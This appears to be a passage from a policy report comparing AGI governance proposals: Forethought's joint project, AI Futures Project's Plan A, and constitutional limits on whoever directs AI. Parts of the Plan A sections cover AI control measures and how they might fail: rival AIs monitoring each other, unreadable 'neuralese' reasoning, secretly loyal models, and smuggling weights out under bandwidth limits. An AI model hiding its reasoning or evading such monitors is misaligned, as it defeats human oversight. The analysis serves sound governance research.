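| Non-founding members, which buy in stages | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. In return they would receive a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. A country that stayed outside could be "in good standing" if it observed the same training limit and did not attack members. It could then buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive some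 of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would probably bring AGI sooner, the opposite of what MIRI wants. The note argues that this is acceptable if it gives one developer a large enough lead to stop and start at will. It also predicts far more safety research once AI systems can do much of it themselves, and so proposes saving the slowdown until then. There may be little time to set up such a project, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may find it hard to put that much, let alone ten times as much, into one project.

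### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Under the draft treaty, major decisions include the choice of company, limits on the AI's model specification, deployment, the release of model weights, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

These rules don't specify which shares count towards the total. Suppose every share does, including unsold shares and those owned by companies, which can't vote. The United States, with 52%, would then win every ordinary vote alone. It could also block any major decision, because everyone else together would have only 48%.

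To pass a major decision, the United States would need at least five other founders. The proposal doesn't say how the other eight founders would divide their 15% of the vote, but an equal split would give each 1.875%. The United States and five others would then satisfy the founder test but hold only about 61.4% of the vote (52 + 5 × 1.875), more than five points short of the required two thirds. With seven others, the United States would still have only 65.1%. All nine founders together would have 67%, a third of a point more than they need. Any single founder, even New Zealand, could then block a major decision unless countries outside the founding group supplied the missing votes.

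The outcome changes if shares without a vote drop out of the total:

| Shares counted | Total points | US alone | US and five other founders | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every share, including unsold and company-held ones | 100 | 52% | 61.4% | 67% |
| Founders' shares, and the 23 points if countries buy them all | 90 | 57.8% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| Founders' shares and the 10 reserved points | 77 | 67.5% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
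| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 91.6% | 100% |

The United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself whenever the total was 78 points or less. That would be the case at the outset, before other countries had bought shares, and would remain so if companies bought nearly all of the 23 points. Major decisions would then need only the agreement of five other founders. But this requirement appears only in the note's summary and its table of proposals. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share, so under some ways of counting, the United States could amend the treaty alone.

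This is probably a drafting error, since the note is plainly meant to check American power, but it would be serious in a real treaty. Intelsat's interim agreement avoided the problem by requiring a fixed margin above the largest member's vote, so the United States always needed partners, whatever happened to the other shares. The AGI treaty could use the same rule, keep the founder test and state that unsold shares count in the total.

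### What the other founders could prevent

The founder test would restrain the United States on some important questions, even with a 52% share. The United States could not release the weights, deploy a model or loosen the limits on the model specification unless five other founders agreed. If a vote on any of these failed, nothing would happen, so the other founders would be protected.

The same rule works badly when the founders need to act. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could block any measure against itself. The list of major decisions also omits approval of individual training runs. A simple majority would presumably decide those, although the project's overall safety policy would need two thirds of the votes. It is also unclear whether "deploy" covers use inside the project. This matters because the decisive step in an intelligence explosion might be to set thousands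 of copies of a model to work on AI research, long before anyone released a product.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends giving the allies only narrow powers. It argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from a small number of decisions, and that letting the United States run everything else makes the scheme quicker and more acceptable to Washington. For the allies, the relevant alternative is an American project in which they have no votes.

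Allies would also have some leverage outside the voting rules. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines nobody can currently replace, and Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such equipment, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival as Europeans did with Airbus. It recommends that they form a coalition before approaching Washington, much as the Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat. The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, but Forethought acknowledges that this could end once the United States owns enough chips to build AGI. The allies might therefore have less leverage after the project begins, when they would need it most.

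### Shutdown switches and divided weights

The proposal adds two physical safeguards because the United States might break the rules, for example by seizing the data centres after the project created AGI. Half of the computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

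Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to divide the weights. In the method's usual form, the project would encrypt the weights with a secret key and choose a random polynomial of degree five whose constant term is the key. Each founder would receive one point on the polynomial's curve. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

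This would protect a stored copy well. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that seized a running data centre might be able to extract them. The scheme also treats the founders equally, although their voting power is unequal, so six allies could unlock the weights without American consent even though they could never win a vote to release them.

The switches would be least reliable in the crisis they are meant for. A government planning to take over the data centres on its territory would try to disconnect the switches first. Engineers could design the hardware to stop whenever it lost contact with the other founders, but then an ordinary network failure, or a cyberattack by a country outside the project, could also stop it. The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, a single government could demand concessions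 by threatening to stop the project, and if several had to agree, they might take too long. Using the switches would also give up the project's lead over its rivals, so a leader would have to be fairly sure that an American takeover was under way.

The note expresses doubt that the United States would accept the switches at all. Forethought offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned the half of the chips on its territory, the other founders could at most halve the project's computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. At that rate, the United States would make up the loss in about eight months, or sooner if its AI systems had begun to speed up research. The threat might still deter a takeover, since even a short delay matters in a race, but destroying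 the chips could not reliably stop one.

The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the divided weights. Its hardware provisions specify only where the computing power must be, so a government could sign it as written without accepting either safeguard.

### The interim term

The treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to replace it with a definitive arrangement within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If it was unclear whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that nobody yet knows how to design a body that might become a world government, and that people will do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.

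Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept such a deal and later give up power. But all parties to that deal expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to accept a similar deal if AI increases its dominance. Five years after AGI, the project might already be powerful enough to ignore demands to renegotiate, and the country with 52% of its votes would have the most to lose from a new arrangement.

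The draft has no rule for a missed deadline. If the definitive arrangement counted as an amendment, the United States could block it and might then argue that the old terms still applied. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force for three years after the target date for replacing it. The founders could make delay less attractive by agreeing now on a default, for example that no country could cast more than 40% of the votes if they missed the deadline.

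### National, private and UN-led alternatives

Forethought compares the joint project with three other ways of developing AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| **A US government project** | Restrains any single country, has more legitimacy, makes formal benefit-sharing more likely and may have a larger lead, with more time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind or making dangerous mistakes, and more people who could leak secrets |
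| **Private companies under regulation** | A monopoly is more likely, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, and governments could improve security | More centralised, with a greater risk of abuse of power and less innovation |
| **A UN-led project** | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or conflict |

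*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The clearest argument against a purely American project is that such safeguards would still depend on the US government, whereas a joint project gives outsiders a formal say. However, a joint project makes decisions more slowly and gives spies more opportunities. Forethought's proposal reduces both problems by leaving routine decisions to the United States, which also limits how much the joint project would differ from a national one.

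*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more private companies that operate under government regulation and sell shares worldwide. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom argues that established property law may hold up better than a new institution, and that companies already exist while a treaty would take time. Investors around the world would also have a personal stake in preserving the arrangement.

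Bostrom also claims that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project. A US project would exclude about 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. Bostrom estimates that its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), would be roughly 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. For worldwide share ownership, it may be 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison doesn't cover a joint project, which would do somewhat better than a national one because it reserves 10% of its equity for countries in good standing. The spread of ownership is also a poor guide to who could control an AGI company in a crisis.

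Forethought argues that a private AGI would by default answer to its chief executive, or to a board that the chief executive might outwit. Company law was not designed to restrain political power, whereas governments have at least some experience of doing so. Forethought also expects that a government would intervene hastily and without foreign partners as a private project approached AGI. Bostrom's plan relies on that government keeping its promise not to intervene.

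A UN-led project would have the strongest claim to speak for everyone, but it is the hardest to imagine. Bostrom observes that no international organisation runs a frontier AGI effort, and that the countries with the power and money to support one have little incentive to do so. Forethought also questions how much global voting would add, arguing that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while extending the vote to eight billion adds fewer than two more. That comparison assumes that each citizen of a member country has a share of control, but under the joint plan citizens would vote for governments, most of which would hold about 2% of the project.

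### China and the risk of a race

The proposal leaves China out of the founding group because the author presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could still join later and buy shares. To make China more likely to join, the proposal also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, although Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a discount in exchange for chip factories. Under the draft treaty, excluding a willing applicant is a major decision, so if every share counted, the United States could not keep China out by itself.

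Intelsat is weak evidence that a shared AGI project could safely leave out a rival such as China. The Soviet Union set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. But the Soviets were behind in the technology and had little reason to want an international system, because most of their long-distance communications were domestic. A Chinese government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have strong reason to build its own.

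Forethought proposes three ways to discourage countries outside the project from competing with it. Countries in good standing would profit from the project without joining it, larger training runs would give the project a lead that rivals could not easily close, and members would deny chips to countries that refused the terms. Belfield's allied scheme would also deny chips to outsiders, but Forethought's project would do so to press them to give up all frontier training it had not allowed. In exchange, outsiders would get promises about their sovereignty, but if the project succeeded, no one could force it to keep those promises. Forethought thinks some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war to stop the United States from building AGI alone. China would have much the same motive for threatening a project run by the United States and eight of its allies.

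A small founding group may still be the fastest way to begin, and Forethought suggests a compromise that gives founders full access to the technology and later members less. Forethought also acknowledges that including China could reduce the risks of a race and of war. The joint project therefore addresses competition among American companies and their allies better than it addresses competition between the United States and China.

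### One project or several

A successful project would concentrate more power in one organisation than any competing company could have. Under the draft treaty, the model specification should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but the project's members would write and amend that specification. Forethought says that if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought also wants voting shares fixed so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

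The note also gives a statistical reason for trusting a coalition of democracies. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. The argument would be stronger if the members had equal votes. The United States has 52% of the votes, so it decides every ordinary question, whatever the median leader thinks. The median matters only for the decisions that need six founders.

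The case for the project therefore depends largely on how likely a single winner is without it. If a rapid intelligence explosion would hand control to whichever company or country came first, a monopoly with nine founders is safer than one with a single owner. If progress is slower and several developers stay close together, the project would itself create the monopoly that its safeguards are meant to control. In Forethought's newsletter edition of the note, the author reports having since become more hesitant about an international project, because an explosion driven by software alone now seems more likely to be muted and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to solve alignment.

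## Designing a slowdown in which rivals inspect each other

AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Unlike Forethought's joint project, which would begin without China, its "Plan A" begins with a deal between China and the United States. Companies in both countries would keep building AI, but more slowly and in data centres that both governments could inspect.

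Plan A is a recommendation told as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. Alexander (2026), who wrote small parts of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would, including by cheating when it benefits them. The authors chose this form because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the draft, objected that readers struggle to tell the plan's recommendations from its predictions, as Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo.

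### From declared chips to a handover

In the story, the two governments agree in 2029 to stop racing, when the world is on course for superintelligence in 2030. They begin by declaring their hardware. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to find nearly all the older ones. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Meanwhile, companies stop training new models for about six months, though customers can still use the existing ones.

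Training resumes in the early 2030s under a joint regime. The same companies train and sell the models, but they have to publish their research and stay below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise together and by the same amount. Each country supervises its own companies, with no global regulator, and publication lets the others see how well it does so. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so they would have little more formal power than the ordinary members of MIRI's treaty.

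In the mid-2030s the governments pause again, this time at AI as capable as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Nobody yet knows whether the systems are trustworthy, so safety depends mainly on *control*, preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Guards search everyone who leaves the data centres, AI systems from rival companies monitor each other's work, and people investigate anything suspicious. Alexander says these precautions would fail against a superintelligence, so the governments stop short of building one.

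The last step, a handover to AI systems, happens only once people are very certain that the systems are aligned. The systems then get the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The story puts this in 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 before the step to superintelligence.

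The slowdown applies to AI capability, but people living through it would still see rapid economic change. In the story, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, while the rest live on a "citizen's dividend". Many critics reject these forecasts. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, which replies to one of them, accepts that the proposals make sense only if AI can become far smarter than people and AGI can cause explosive growth.

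### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors contrast Plan A with four other courses the United States could take:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| **B** | Sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time |
| **C** | Spends its lead over China on making AI safer |
| **D** | Races to superintelligence |
| **S** | Joins an agreement to shut down frontier AI development |

Mowshowitz describes Plan D as roughly the course the world is already on. Plan S resembles MIRI's treaty. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one of its authors says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The project nevertheless prefers Plan A because it expects any agreement to end, and it puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years at about half. Alexander cites the American–Russian treaties on nuclear arsenals, which lasted a few decades before lapsing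 in 2026. If a halt also lapsed and little had changed in the meantime, the race would start again.

In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who study alignment with the help of AI are likely to converge on wrong answers. But he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

One of Plan A's co-authors argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value. Safety research on one kind of AI may not apply to the next, and researchers who had paused before the transformer was invented would have had to discard most of their work. Five years spent studying highly capable systems could therefore reduce the danger more than ten years spent studying weaker ones. The co-author also warns that an early or badly run slowdown could do more harm than good, since it might use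 up political support and the leaders' head start while chips accumulate. This is a serious objection to founding institutions as early as possible, although the co-author still thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than none.

Since publication, Kokotajlo has changed his advice on how to begin. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China.

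### Why the research would be public

Companies under Plan A would publish nearly all their AI research, including code, training methods and experimental results. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. The supplement *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls this "total research transparency" and explains how it could work. Some data centres would only run approved models for customers. Training and experiments would take place in separate research centres, where no person could view model weights directly. Anyone could request other information from these centres, or rent computing power there and test unfinished models.

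To keep the weights from leaking out among the published files, the research centres could send out only about one megabyte of data per second. Alexander says that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, but that depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than 12 days, and only a model hundreds of times larger would take decades. However, the public would receive a copy of everything sent, so a thief would also have to disguise the weights as something else.

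Somebody has to decide which models and methods are safe, and at present the only experts with the latest information work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. The main argument for publishing the evidence is that academics, competitors and courts could find mistakes that a small group of officials had missed. The second is that a company or government would find it much harder to train an AI to be secretly loyal to it if outsiders could examine every stage of training.

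Publication should also weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text, which people can monitor. A company might still develop "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read, for fear that a competitor will do so first. If every company could immediately copy the method, developing it would bring little advantage.

This last argument is the weakest, because being first can be worthwhile even when others copy quickly, and researchers like to publish. A commenter on the announcement reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted that regulation must do "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown".

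Another commenter doubts that regulation under Plan A could slow progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method. Academics notice that the company's model seems more intelligent, but the American regulator is small and busy with other complaints. By the time officials have talked to their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic fight over it. Plan A would require many more separate judgements of this kind than a fixed limit on chips would.

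Publication would have other drawbacks. The *Transparency Plan* expects opposition from leading companies, which would lose their trade secrets, and from parts of the US government, which would be giving information to a rival. Companies might avoid experiments that could make their models look bad. They would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free, so the *Transparency Plan* suggests large public subsidies for it.

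### How much a hidden project could copy

The greatest security drawback of total transparency is that a secret AI project could also read the published research. The *Transparency Plan* compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under *filtered transparency*, researchers work inside a secure area and only approved, partly censored reports leave it, although staff can still take ideas home with them. Under *algorithmic security*, researchers and auditors live on site and can send almost nothing out.

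One co-author has estimated how much progress in capability would leak to hidden projects under each arrangement. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A thief gets the benefit of the training compute by stealing the finished weights. The total is therefore the average of two leak rates:

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available to the public |
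|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The co-author's table labels the figures for algorithms as the share "defended", but the totals are correct only if the figures are the share leaked, as the *Transparency Plan* presents them. The figures are rough guesses, and the supplement says it was not written by security experts.

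The result also depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms and data. Total transparency would leak about 21% if they supplied a fifth of it, and 67% if they supplied all of it. Publishing research is therefore much safer when AI improves mainly through larger training runs.

Like MIRI, a commenter on the announcement would rather restrict the spread of new ideas. Only researchers with security clearance would see them, and China and the United States would each have officials in the other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know of any method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and each could run it in secret. The deal would survive only if both feared the technology too much to use it even when nobody could catch them.

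### Privacy for customers

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but objects to what the plan would let governments see of everyone else. Inspectors would have physical access to the data passing through the data centres, and most of the economy is expected to depend on AI. The plan allows some fully private services, which keep no record of their customers' requests, but limits them to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Partly private services could use the equivalent of 100 million, and services without this protection 100 billion. If all three reached their limits, fully private services would have about a millionth of the total capacity.

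One author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies control AI and the public knows less about it. The author added that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. This concession is useful, but a government could still ignore a higher limit, and the plan has no penalty for governments that secretly keep the data.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

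Plan A relies mainly on hardware for progress because inspectors can count and guard chips more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. Additional compute would also let companies absorb a *safety tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of using a safer method. For example, they could keep a model's reasoning readable and make up for the lost efficiency with a larger training run.

The drawback is a *compute overhang*, which some writers call "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, the rivals would have far more chips than when it began, perhaps 10 to 100 times as many by Kokotajlo's estimate, and could use them to automate AI research much faster. The proposed remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country would build its new data centres within reach of the other's army, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. According to Forethought's *Plan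 A's problem with dry tinder*, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working.

The authors expect that if the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own data centres rather than let the other capture them. One co-author argues that more distant sites would be worse, because their owner might start a war by trying to defend them. Both countries would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal, so that a failed agreement would return them roughly to where they started.

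Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host the data centres. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Friedman also doubts that making infrastructure vulnerable necessarily produces stability. Mowshowitz thinks the two countries would agree if they earned enough from hosting. That income would have to persuade them to accept becoming targets as well as hosting a foreign industry.

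### How fast a broken deal could become dangerous

Forethought sympathises with Plan A but worries that its remedy could make the original danger worse. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows by a factor of 10ⁿ, the explosion therefore speeds up by a factor of 5ⁿ. Forethought applies this to the amount of hardware in the story:

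| When the deal breaks down | Growth in compute since 2030 | Increase in speed | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold (10²) | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold (10⁴) | 5⁴ = 625 times | About 14 hours |

The figure for 2040 uses the middle of the paper's range for growth in compute after 2033. At the ends of that range, the explosion would be about 240 or 1,600 times faster.

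A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a year of progress could fit into a day, because some steps take time however many chips are available. An experiment that takes a week to produce a result would still take a week with more hardware. This objection is a good reason to distrust the figure for 2040, which assumes that the fivefold rule holds over four successive tenfold increases. The warning for 2033 requires less extrapolation, and even a two-month explosion would leave governments little time to respond.

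Algorithms could create an overhang too. Companies would publish methods that the governments then judged too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough hardware to do this. Each might fear that another was about to, and be tempted to move first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If the present race is 99% likely to end in extinction, making a later race faster adds little risk. But if the risk is 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the conditions for one.

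### Detection, speed and the will to destroy

Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to prevent countries from violating the slowdown, but Forethought doubts that it would. An inspector would first have to notice the violation, perhaps within hours. The country breaking the rules could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, and copy its new model elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed.

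The other side would then have to act quickly. A country planning to break the deal could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, but China and Europe could break the deal together.

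Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to destroy anything. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation. By the same logic, China might let an American violation go unpunished because it expects the United States to destroy Chinese data centres if it destroys American ones. Such an exchange would also leave China further behind. It would have more than half as much compute as the United States under the plan in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both fell back on their reserves.

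The economic cost would be enormous too. Destroying the data centres would achieve little if the other country could quickly replace them, so governments would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale.

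*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a related weakness. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run had become dangerous. A government might also trigger the destruction for other reasons, such as expecting its rival's more AI-dependent economy to suffer more than its own. Leaders who foresaw this might never agree to put their data centres at risk.

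Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would let AI systems make a military decision years before Plan A considers them safe enough to do so. A false alarm could also destroy much of the world economy.

### Freezing hardware and improving software first

Forethought instead proposes banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a broken agreement would be less dangerous and governments could pause more easily.

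Forethought accepts that hardware progress is probably safer for alignment, since large models with readable reasoning are easier to monitor than small, efficient ones that use neuralese. New algorithms would also leak to hidden projects. Better security would help, as would favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale or on specialised hardware that hidden projects lack.

Forethought isn't sure whether starting with software or hardware is safer overall, but leans towards software because a mistake would be easier to correct. If neuralese proved too hard to align, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take time. If they had started with hardware and then found that they could not detect violations quickly, they would have to persuade companies and voters to destroy very expensive data centres and factories.

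Readers of Forethought's essay replied that software is less predictable, because one new method could suddenly make AI much more capable. They also said it is harder to govern, because officials would have to judge individual ideas. Software also fits badly with open research, because the leak estimates above suggest that total transparency would give away about two thirds of progress if all of it came from algorithms. A government that chose software first would probably have to give up much of the public scrutiny that Plan A considers its main benefit.

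One of Plan A's authors accepts that building more data centres is wise only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter proposed "Plan A*", which would restrict compute but let algorithms advance, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to dismantle the chip industry's supply chain altogether, so that any new race would have to wait 10 to 20 years for new factories. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more if everyone else had given theirs up.

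Forethought also worries that Plan A would leave China in a stronger position if the agreement collapsed, because it would let China nearly catch up with the United States in compute and give it access to the same algorithms. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the danger from misaligned AI by more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance, but would prefer a version that preserved the present balance of power. China might be less willing to sign that version.

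### Disputes and human judgement

Plan A gives much more detail on how governments would inspect each other's data centres than on how they would settle disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. American regulators consider it dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, so the American president telephones Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties usually exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. It adds that states will hesitate to expose their economies to destruction without a procedure for resolving lesser disputes.

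An author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even without one, open research and the threat of compute destruction would improve on the present situation. That may be true once the deal is running, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign. A formal procedure, however, would raise the same dispute over vetoes as MIRI's Executive Council.

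Another critic observes that when the plan describes how it could fail, the monitoring mostly works and people are at fault. Regulators defer to the companies they supervise, officials approve a weak safety argument because they want the project to succeed, or a leader decides it is time to pull ahead and dares others to intervene. The critic proposes that everyone who handles the evidence should commit in advance to standards such as telling the truth even when it hurts them and repairing harm they have caused. A pledge might help an official who is afraid to report bad news, but it would do little to restrain a president who had already decided to race, unless a court, a legislature or another government had the power to stop the training run.

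## Writing constitutional limits on whoever directs the AI

Nobody will have the power to stop, replace or overrule whoever directs the AI in a crisis unless a rule has already granted it and other people are ready to back them. In a state, the constitution provides such rules. MIRI's treaty, Forethought's joint project and Plan A each include parts of a constitution, such as vetoes and voting thresholds, but all three leave gaps in how people could exercise this power.

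### Seven clauses

An organisation that directs advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a treaty body, would need a constitution with at least seven clauses:

| Clause | Main choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may instruct the AI** | One officer, a council, or several bodies with separate fields | One person can abuse the power, while a council may be slow |
| **Which decisions need a supermajority** | A short list of dangerous steps, or everything important | A short list may omit the decisive step, while a long one lets a minority block routine work |
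| **Who can halt the AI** | Any one of several bodies, or several together | One body can threaten a halt to win concessions, while a group may act too late |
| **Who reviews decisions** | Staff, or outsiders with access to models and internal records | Staff depend on the people they review, while outsiders may leak secrets or lack expertise |
| **How officials lose office** | Fixed terms, removal for misconduct, or removal at will | Secure officials may stop listening, while insecure ones may obey whoever can dismiss them |
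| **How the rules change** | A simple majority, a supermajority, or a second body's approval | Leaders may remove their own limits, or nobody may be able to correct a mistake |
| **When powers expire** | On a fixed date, after a stated event, or never | A power may lapse while people still need it, or renewal may become routine |

The clauses depend on one another. The review clause gives little protection if council members can dismiss the auditors, and a supermajority rule gives none if a simple majority can repeal it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others.

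Hall, a political economist who has helped design oversight of content moderation at Meta, adds that the people a constitution binds must have reasons to obey it. The example, from the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, is England after the revolution of 1688. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of its loans, and it generally complied because it also needed Parliament's money.

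Many review procedures lack this kind of backing. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes one from the European Union. National parliaments with a third of the allocated votes can object that a proposed law covers matters member states should handle themselves. The European Commission must then review its proposal, but may keep it unchanged. When twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of support among member governments. An AI reviewer with similar powers could object to a training run but could not stop it.

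Hall asks whether any engineer should be able to stop an AI's release, after which managers would have to prove it safe. Before the Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, employees had seen problems, but managers overruled or ignored them. Rost adds that whoever has the power to halt an AI must be able to use it with the abilities they actually have, since a parliament could never use the power if it first had to understand how a superintelligence reasons.

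### Entrenching limits and letting powers expire

Making a rule hard to change, or *entrenching* it, stops leaders from removing limits that inconvenience them. But anyone writing rules for a technology that doesn't yet exist will make mistakes, and entrenchment makes those mistakes hard to correct.

Technical figures are especially unsuitable for entrenchment. A fixed ceiling on training compute, for example, becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. Drafters could instead entrench the ceiling's purpose and the body that sets it. That body might lower the ceiling by a simple majority but raise it only by a supermajority. A majority could still abuse the power to lower it, for example to cripple one member's industry.

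An expiry date on an emergency power changes who benefits from a deadlock. Suppose a council of nine needs six votes to change any rule. Four members who like an emergency power can block its repeal indefinitely. If the power instead lapses after two years unless six members vote to renew it, four members who distrust it can end it by withholding their votes.

Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Rost also cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that the mechanisms for ending emergency powers are weaker than those for granting them. He also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who argued that governments made such powers routine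 over the twentieth century.

It is safer for powers to expire unless renewed and for limits to stay in force unless repealed. If a ban on using AI against political opponents expired every few years, a government could escape it by blocking the renewal vote. Neither rule would stop a ruler who was already strong enough to ignore the constitution, a problem that Forethought's temporary treaty also faces.

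### Why a model specification does not bind its authors

A constitution binds people, so it needs a different means of enforcement from a model specification, which a developer enforces mainly by training its model to follow it. A constitution works because someone else, such as a court, can refuse or punish an official who breaks it.

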